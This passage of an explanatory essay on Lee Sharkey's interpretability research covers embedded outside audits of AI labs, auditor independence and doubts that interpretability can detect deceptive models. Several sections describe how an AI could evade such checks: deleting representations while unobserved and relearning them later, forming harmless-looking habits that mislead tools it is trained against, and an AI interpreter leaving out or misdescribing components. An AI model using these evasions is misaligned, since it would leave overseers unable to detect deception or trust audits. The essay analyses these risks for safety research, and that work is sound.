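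OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may get various materials, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training (OpenAI's list, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The company hosts the assessors in a secure on-site environment, much as Casper and colleagues proposed.

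Most of this is outside-the-box access, which meets a need that interpretability would not. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the "Hugging Face incident", an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This supports the 2023 argument for auditing what a system can affect while it is still in development.

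Only Goodfire has a clearly stated role in studying model internals. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse them. METR will sample outputs from checkpoints and study records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will get models, checkpoints and training data, as well as tools and computing power for independent tests, but the description does not mention activations or parameters. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover raw written reasoning, transcripts and internal evaluations, but do not mention activations or parameters either. Anthropic's "employee-like" access could in principle include both, but the phrase does not guarantee it.

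OpenAI's programme also falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. By 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

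Governments have not settled how much access auditors should have. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and a promise to hire an auditor does not determine what the auditor may inspect.

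Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to give those evaluators adequate access. That access can include a model's written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. It can also include the model's internals where appropriate, but the code does not give every outside auditor a right to them. The EU has not adopted the 2023 proposal to require approval for training runs. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but they do not need permission to train them.

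### Can Goodfire be an independent auditor?

Sharkey and colleagues wanted external auditors so that the people judging a system would have incentives aligned with the public interest. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that a developer's own staff may go easy on a model to avoid slowing down their colleagues, even if the company means well. Apollo concedes that outside auditors also have "some perverse incentives" and warns that audits can create false confidence.

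Goodfire, where Sharkey now works, is outside OpenAI but has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Goodfire has backing from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition OpenAI had explored because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence that it wants to stay independent, but both AI companies still have an interest in its success, and it has an interest in their goodwill. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce these conflicts of interest but cannot remove them.

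A bigger problem is that the work is mainly for OpenAI. According to the announcement, Goodfire's main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Contract work may well make the models safer, and it brings interpretability into a leading developer's safety process, as the 2023 paper recommended. But it is not the external audit the paper describes, in which someone independent checks the developer's claims on the public's behalf.

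Transluce is closer to that model. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, which has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whereas Sharkey and his co-authors wanted auditors to be able to report to a regulator with the power to stop a deployment. Transluce has stronger guarantees of independence than Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI, but under the announced terms it has no stated access to model internals, where Goodfire's access is clearest. Letting independent auditors use Goodfire's tools on the same models would come closer to the 2023 proposal.

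## How does he answer those who doubt that interpretability will be ready in time?

An auditor with full access to a model's parameters still needs a method for interpreting them, and no method can yet do that for a large model. If dangerous systems arrive before the methods are ready, developers and regulators will have to judge those systems in some other way. Since 2024, Sharkey has lowered his expectations for how much people will understand, and he now hopes a different method will provide that understanding.

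### The 2024 roadmap

In *Sparsify*, Sharkey (2024) saw "a relatively clear roadmap" to a world in which mechanistic interpretability is useful for safety. He published this research agenda in April 2024, while he was at Apollo and sparse autoencoders were still his main tool. He describes interpretability as a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, describe in words what each part does, and test the descriptions by using them to predict the effect of removing a part. The descriptions should be short as well as accurate, because a printout of every parameter would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing.

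| Objective | Planned end |
|---|---|
| Improve sparse autoencoders | April 2025 |
| "Decompile" networks into a readable form | October 2025 |
| Group the parts into larger units, such as circuits | April 2026 |
| Describe the parts automatically and in depth | Open |
| Apply the results to safety tests and other uses | Open |

To decompile a network, researchers would train an autoencoder at every layer. They would then train small networks called transcoders to predict each layer's active dictionary items from those active in the layer before. A chain of transcoders would do the same job as the original network, but compute with dictionary items instead of neurons. Sharkey hoped that developers of large models would routinely produce decompiled versions at their own expense, so that auditors always had one to study. Regulators could then write rules about a network's internal properties.

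The fourth objective is a form of automated interpretability, in which AI describes a network's parts. Earlier attempts had labelled neurons only by the inputs that activate them or the outputs they lead to. Sharkey proposed first sweeping forward through the network, explaining each part by the earlier parts that activate it. A backward sweep would then explain each part by its later effects. Repeating the sweeps would let each description draw on the others. For example, a unit in an image model might look like a simple detector of curves facing one way, until its connections show that curves facing the other way suppress it.

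Sharkey thought AI safety would be "in a pretty great place" if researchers met these objectives. He felt most of them were within reach, though not for a single team. He called the dates high-variance estimates, and they turned out to be optimistic. Fourteen months later he wrote about a crisis in sparse dictionary methods. By December 2026 the second objective was more than a year overdue, because even his team's newer method had not produced a description that anyone could run in place of a language model.

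### How long would a full explanation be?

Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research challenged the agenda in the comments beneath Sharkey's post on the Alignment Forum. The site collects much of the exchange in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*. Greenblatt worried that the post assumed sparse autoencoders worked, and he would have bet against mild improvements making them good enough. His standard was a set of short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components, meaning that a model rebuilt from the explanations should predict text at least as well as the original did after three quarters of its training.

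Sharkey asked whether the problem was the goal rather than the method. Greenblatt replied that he had no clear reason to think the goal impossible, but several reasons to think it very hard. He put the chance of full success at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes human researchers obsolete. These are one person's rough guesses, and he still called the work a decent bet. The parameter decomposition that Sharkey's team published in 2026 recovered 12% on a small model using pieces of the network itself, and explanations in words would probably recover less.

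Greenblatt also argued that a full explanation of a network may have to be about as long as the network. A 10-terabyte model might need a 10-terabyte manual, which is as long as about 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 copies, but someone reading one copy a week would still need about 1,900 years to finish. Alternatively, researchers might never produce the full manual and instead generate the relevant pages whenever they had a question.

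Sharkey accepted the estimate and suggested that AIs could do "the heavy lifting". Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible and probably necessary, but his 5% already allowed for it. He had said in a footnote that he would count it as success if people knew how to interpret a model fully and left the labour to powerful AIs. Sharkey's reply therefore addresses the length of the manual, but not Greenblatt's doubt that researchers will work out how to write one.

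Another researcher, Erik Jenner, questioned whether sparse autoencoders shorten the description at all, since they add more parts and lose some accuracy. Sharkey answered that researchers need to describe what a network does with its data, not just the network itself. A full description would list how every input interacts with every parameter, so a description longer than the network could still be a large compression. When Jenner pressed for exact definitions of a "part" and of when one is "active", Sharkey said he would also like a formal version but was not well placed to supply it. His argument gives a reason to look for regularities across inputs, but it does not show that the manual would be shorter than Greenblatt feared.

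### One part in a million

Sharkey's other reply was that different uses require different amounts of understanding. He suggested that auditing a model for deception might only require detecting when its "deception circuits" are active, which could mean explaining only 0.0001% of the network. Training a model against an interpretability tool might require understanding "99.99...99%" of the network, because training could otherwise push the unwanted behaviour into whatever the tool misses. He made up both percentages to illustrate the point.

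One ten-thousandth of a percent of a 10-terabyte model is 10 megabytes, about as much text as ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, which a person could read in a few months. Finding the right 10 megabytes is difficult, like choosing the right ten books from a library of 10 million. An auditor could look for parts that become active when the model deceives someone, then alter them to see whether the deception stops. But this requires examples of the model deceiving someone, and an auditor who suspects a well-hidden deception may have none.

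The targeted method that Vigouroux and Sharkey published in 2026 has the same limitation, because it searches only for the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs. The researchers knew which lines of Python they were interested in. An auditor looking for deception would have to choose the inputs without knowing when the model deceives people.

Understanding a small part of a network is enough for some purposes. If auditors find one deception mechanism, they can monitor it, and any activity they detect is useful evidence even if they understand nothing else about the network. But detecting no activity shows only that this mechanism is inactive, and the unexplained part of the network may contain others.

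### What if there is no deception mechanism to find?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that auditing models for deception this way was out of reach. He thought the field's results were too elementary for the job. One of its best-known discoveries was the "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Segerie joked that researchers might be on track to reverse engineer "regex", a standard tool for matching patterns in text. He thought preventing deception was more workable, for example by testing whether models had the abilities they would need for it.

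Sharkey's team had found nothing close to a deception mechanism by late 2026, so the complaint about elementary results is still reasonable. But prevention is difficult too, because it relies on behavioural tests for the abilities that deception requires, and a model's failure on such a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a deeper problem in a 2023 essay on "deep deceptiveness". He imagined an AI whose developers have trained it out of deceptive thoughts, but which still pursues a goal that deception would serve. It arrives at the same result through a series of thoughts that each look harmless, so a detector for deceptive thoughts would find nothing.

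Sharkey replied to this essay that Soares's example combined several methods from Sharkey's own 2022 list of ways an AI might defeat interpretability tools. In one, an AI deletes dangerous representations while nobody is watching, so that it looks safe at the next inspection, and relearns them later. In another, an AI follows stored conclusions without repeating the reasoning behind them. Sharkey had therefore already treated the problem as real, but listing these methods does not prevent an AI from using them.

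In a later exchange about that list, Sharkey argued that many of these strategies would be extremely unlikely to work unless the AI had coherent internal representations to organise them. If so, a good enough tool could find those representations. Joe Collman disagreed. He argued that developers who keep training a model until their tools stop flagging problems could select for harmless-looking habits that happen to mislead the tools, even if the model has no plan to mislead them. He thought this much less likely if developers do not train against the tools. This is a practical reason to keep some interpretability methods out of training and use them only for checking, at least until researchers know whether the methods stay reliable when trained against.

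### Slow returns and imperfect reliability

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that modern AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour people may be unable to reduce to a short account of the parts, and that a decade of work had produced little of practical use. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how a large model picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a partial explanation, which held up less well when they changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns of activity across the whole network without tracing each one to its smallest parts.

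Sharkey's other writing suggests how he would respond. In *Sparsify* he criticised similar studies, in which researchers choose a task and then look for the parts of the network that perform it. He argued that the network may not divide its work the way people do. He wanted algorithms to find the structure first, across all of a network's data, and researchers to ask questions afterwards. This should be much faster than months of manual work on each behaviour. But sparse autoencoders were such a method, and their disappointing results are also on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list.

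When a commenter suggested that researchers might lack the right framework for studying brains and other intelligent systems, Sharkey agreed, but said the "sluggish pace" of computational neuroscience did not show how far away the right one was; it could be close to current ideas. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the framework soon. His own record shows how hard this is to predict. Before *Sparsify*, he had expected sparse autoencoders to remain a central method for the foreseeable future, though he added that the future was "not very foreseeable".

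Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is a more sympathetic critic. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. Four months later he argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems. Interpretability tools make errors that researchers struggle to measure, and proving that a model contains no deception is much harder than finding an example of it. Nanda still recommends using interpretability tools as one of several imperfect defences, since a deceptive system would have to get past all of them.

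In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He now favours whatever works, including simple probes and reading a model's written reasoning. He and Greenblatt had already taken part in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, which discussed whether researchers should prioritise work with immediate uses. One argument in favour was that others can judge such work more easily. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to use dictionary methods, including for lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods.

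Nanda and Sharkey agree that behavioural tests are not enough and that interpretability can help, but they differ over how much reliability to aim for. If several partial defences are enough, the tools are already worth using, and each improvement makes them more valuable. Sharkey wants something closer to assurance about how models will behave in situations nobody has tested, which requires methods that do not yet exist for large models. Nanda's position fits the current evidence better, but it also implies that developers may have to choose between releasing very capable systems without strong assurance and holding them back. Sharkey is pursuing more ambitious research to try to avoid that choice.

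### "Solid ground to stand on"

By June 2025 Sharkey was making a narrower claim. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked what the eventual aim was for large reasoning models. Sharkey said that people would probably not understand everything in such a model, but that a good set of components would give them "solid ground to stand on" when they investigated something in particular, such as deception. Filan suggested that AI could then interpret the rest if necessary. Sharkey agreed and called automation "the ultimate aim". He hoped that automated interpretation would miss fewer things if it started from better components.

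This position is easier to defend than the 2024 roadmap. A biologist can study one disease without understanding every process in the body, as long as the basic units are the right ones. The position also answers part of Greenblatt's objection, because nobody has to understand the whole network if they can reliably find the parts that matter for their question. But the hope that little will be missed still depends on covering nearly all of the network, with AI doing the work that people cannot.

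People would then have to trust the AI that wrote the descriptions. They could check some of its work by using a description to predict what happens when they remove a component, as *Sparsify* proposed. An AI could still hide something by leaving out a component or describing it misleadingly, and a few spot checks might miss this. An older model that people have more reason to trust would reduce the risk of sabotage, but it might be too weak to understand what it was describing.

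### Three months to three years

In the same interview, Filan asked how soon the method would explain why related concepts have similar directions in activation space. Sharkey said this would probably require a version that worked on larger models. He said he would be "speculating irresponsibly" if he predicted when that would exist, but he hoped it would take between three months and three years. That range, from about September 2025 to June 2028, is for a scalable method, not a finished test for deception.

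The method he was describing then required a lot of memory, because its components were full-sized, and a lot of compute, because each training step ran the network forwards and backwards twice. According to the paper, the compute needed might grow with the square of the model's size, so a model a thousand times larger would take a million times more compute to decompose. Sharkey considered this a pessimistic upper limit, and his team published a more efficient version the same month.

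Halfway through the forecast period, in December 2026, the largest language model his team had fully decomposed had 67 million parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes, Greenblatt's imaginary 10-terabyte model would have 5 trillion, about 75,000 times as many. The forecast could still come true, since a well-funded team can sometimes scale up a method by several orders of magnitude by buying more computing power. But money may not be enough, because when Cao and colleagues tried the method on single matrices from models with billions of parameters, the results were close to chance.

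Meanwhile, the systems he wants to understand are improving quickly. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newest tasks, most of which involve software. If that rate held until June 2028, they would reach more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. This is only an extrapolation, and being able to do longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. Still, a method that arrives in 2028 and works on 2026 models could be too late for the systems where it is most needed.

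Faster progress in AI should also speed up interpretability research. AI agents are especially useful when a computer can score their results, and a computer can score how well a decomposition reproduces a network's outputs. It is harder to score whether the pieces are the network's real mechanisms or whether a description in words is correct. Jenner pressed Sharkey on these questions in 2024, and automation will help less with them until researchers agree on what counts as a right answer.

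### Behavioural tests in the meantime

In their 2023 auditing paper, Sharkey and his colleagues at Apollo recommend improving behavioural tests until interpretability is good enough, which evaluators can do without explaining the whole network. This is more practical than demanding that developers wait for complete understanding.

The stopgap works best while models are too weak to recognise tests or plan around them. It becomes less reliable as models improve, which is when assurance is most needed. Testing is also getting harder, as METR acknowledges in the title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If neither kind of evidence is good enough, regulators could slow development until the methods caught up, but only if they had the powers over training runs that the 2023 paper proposed.
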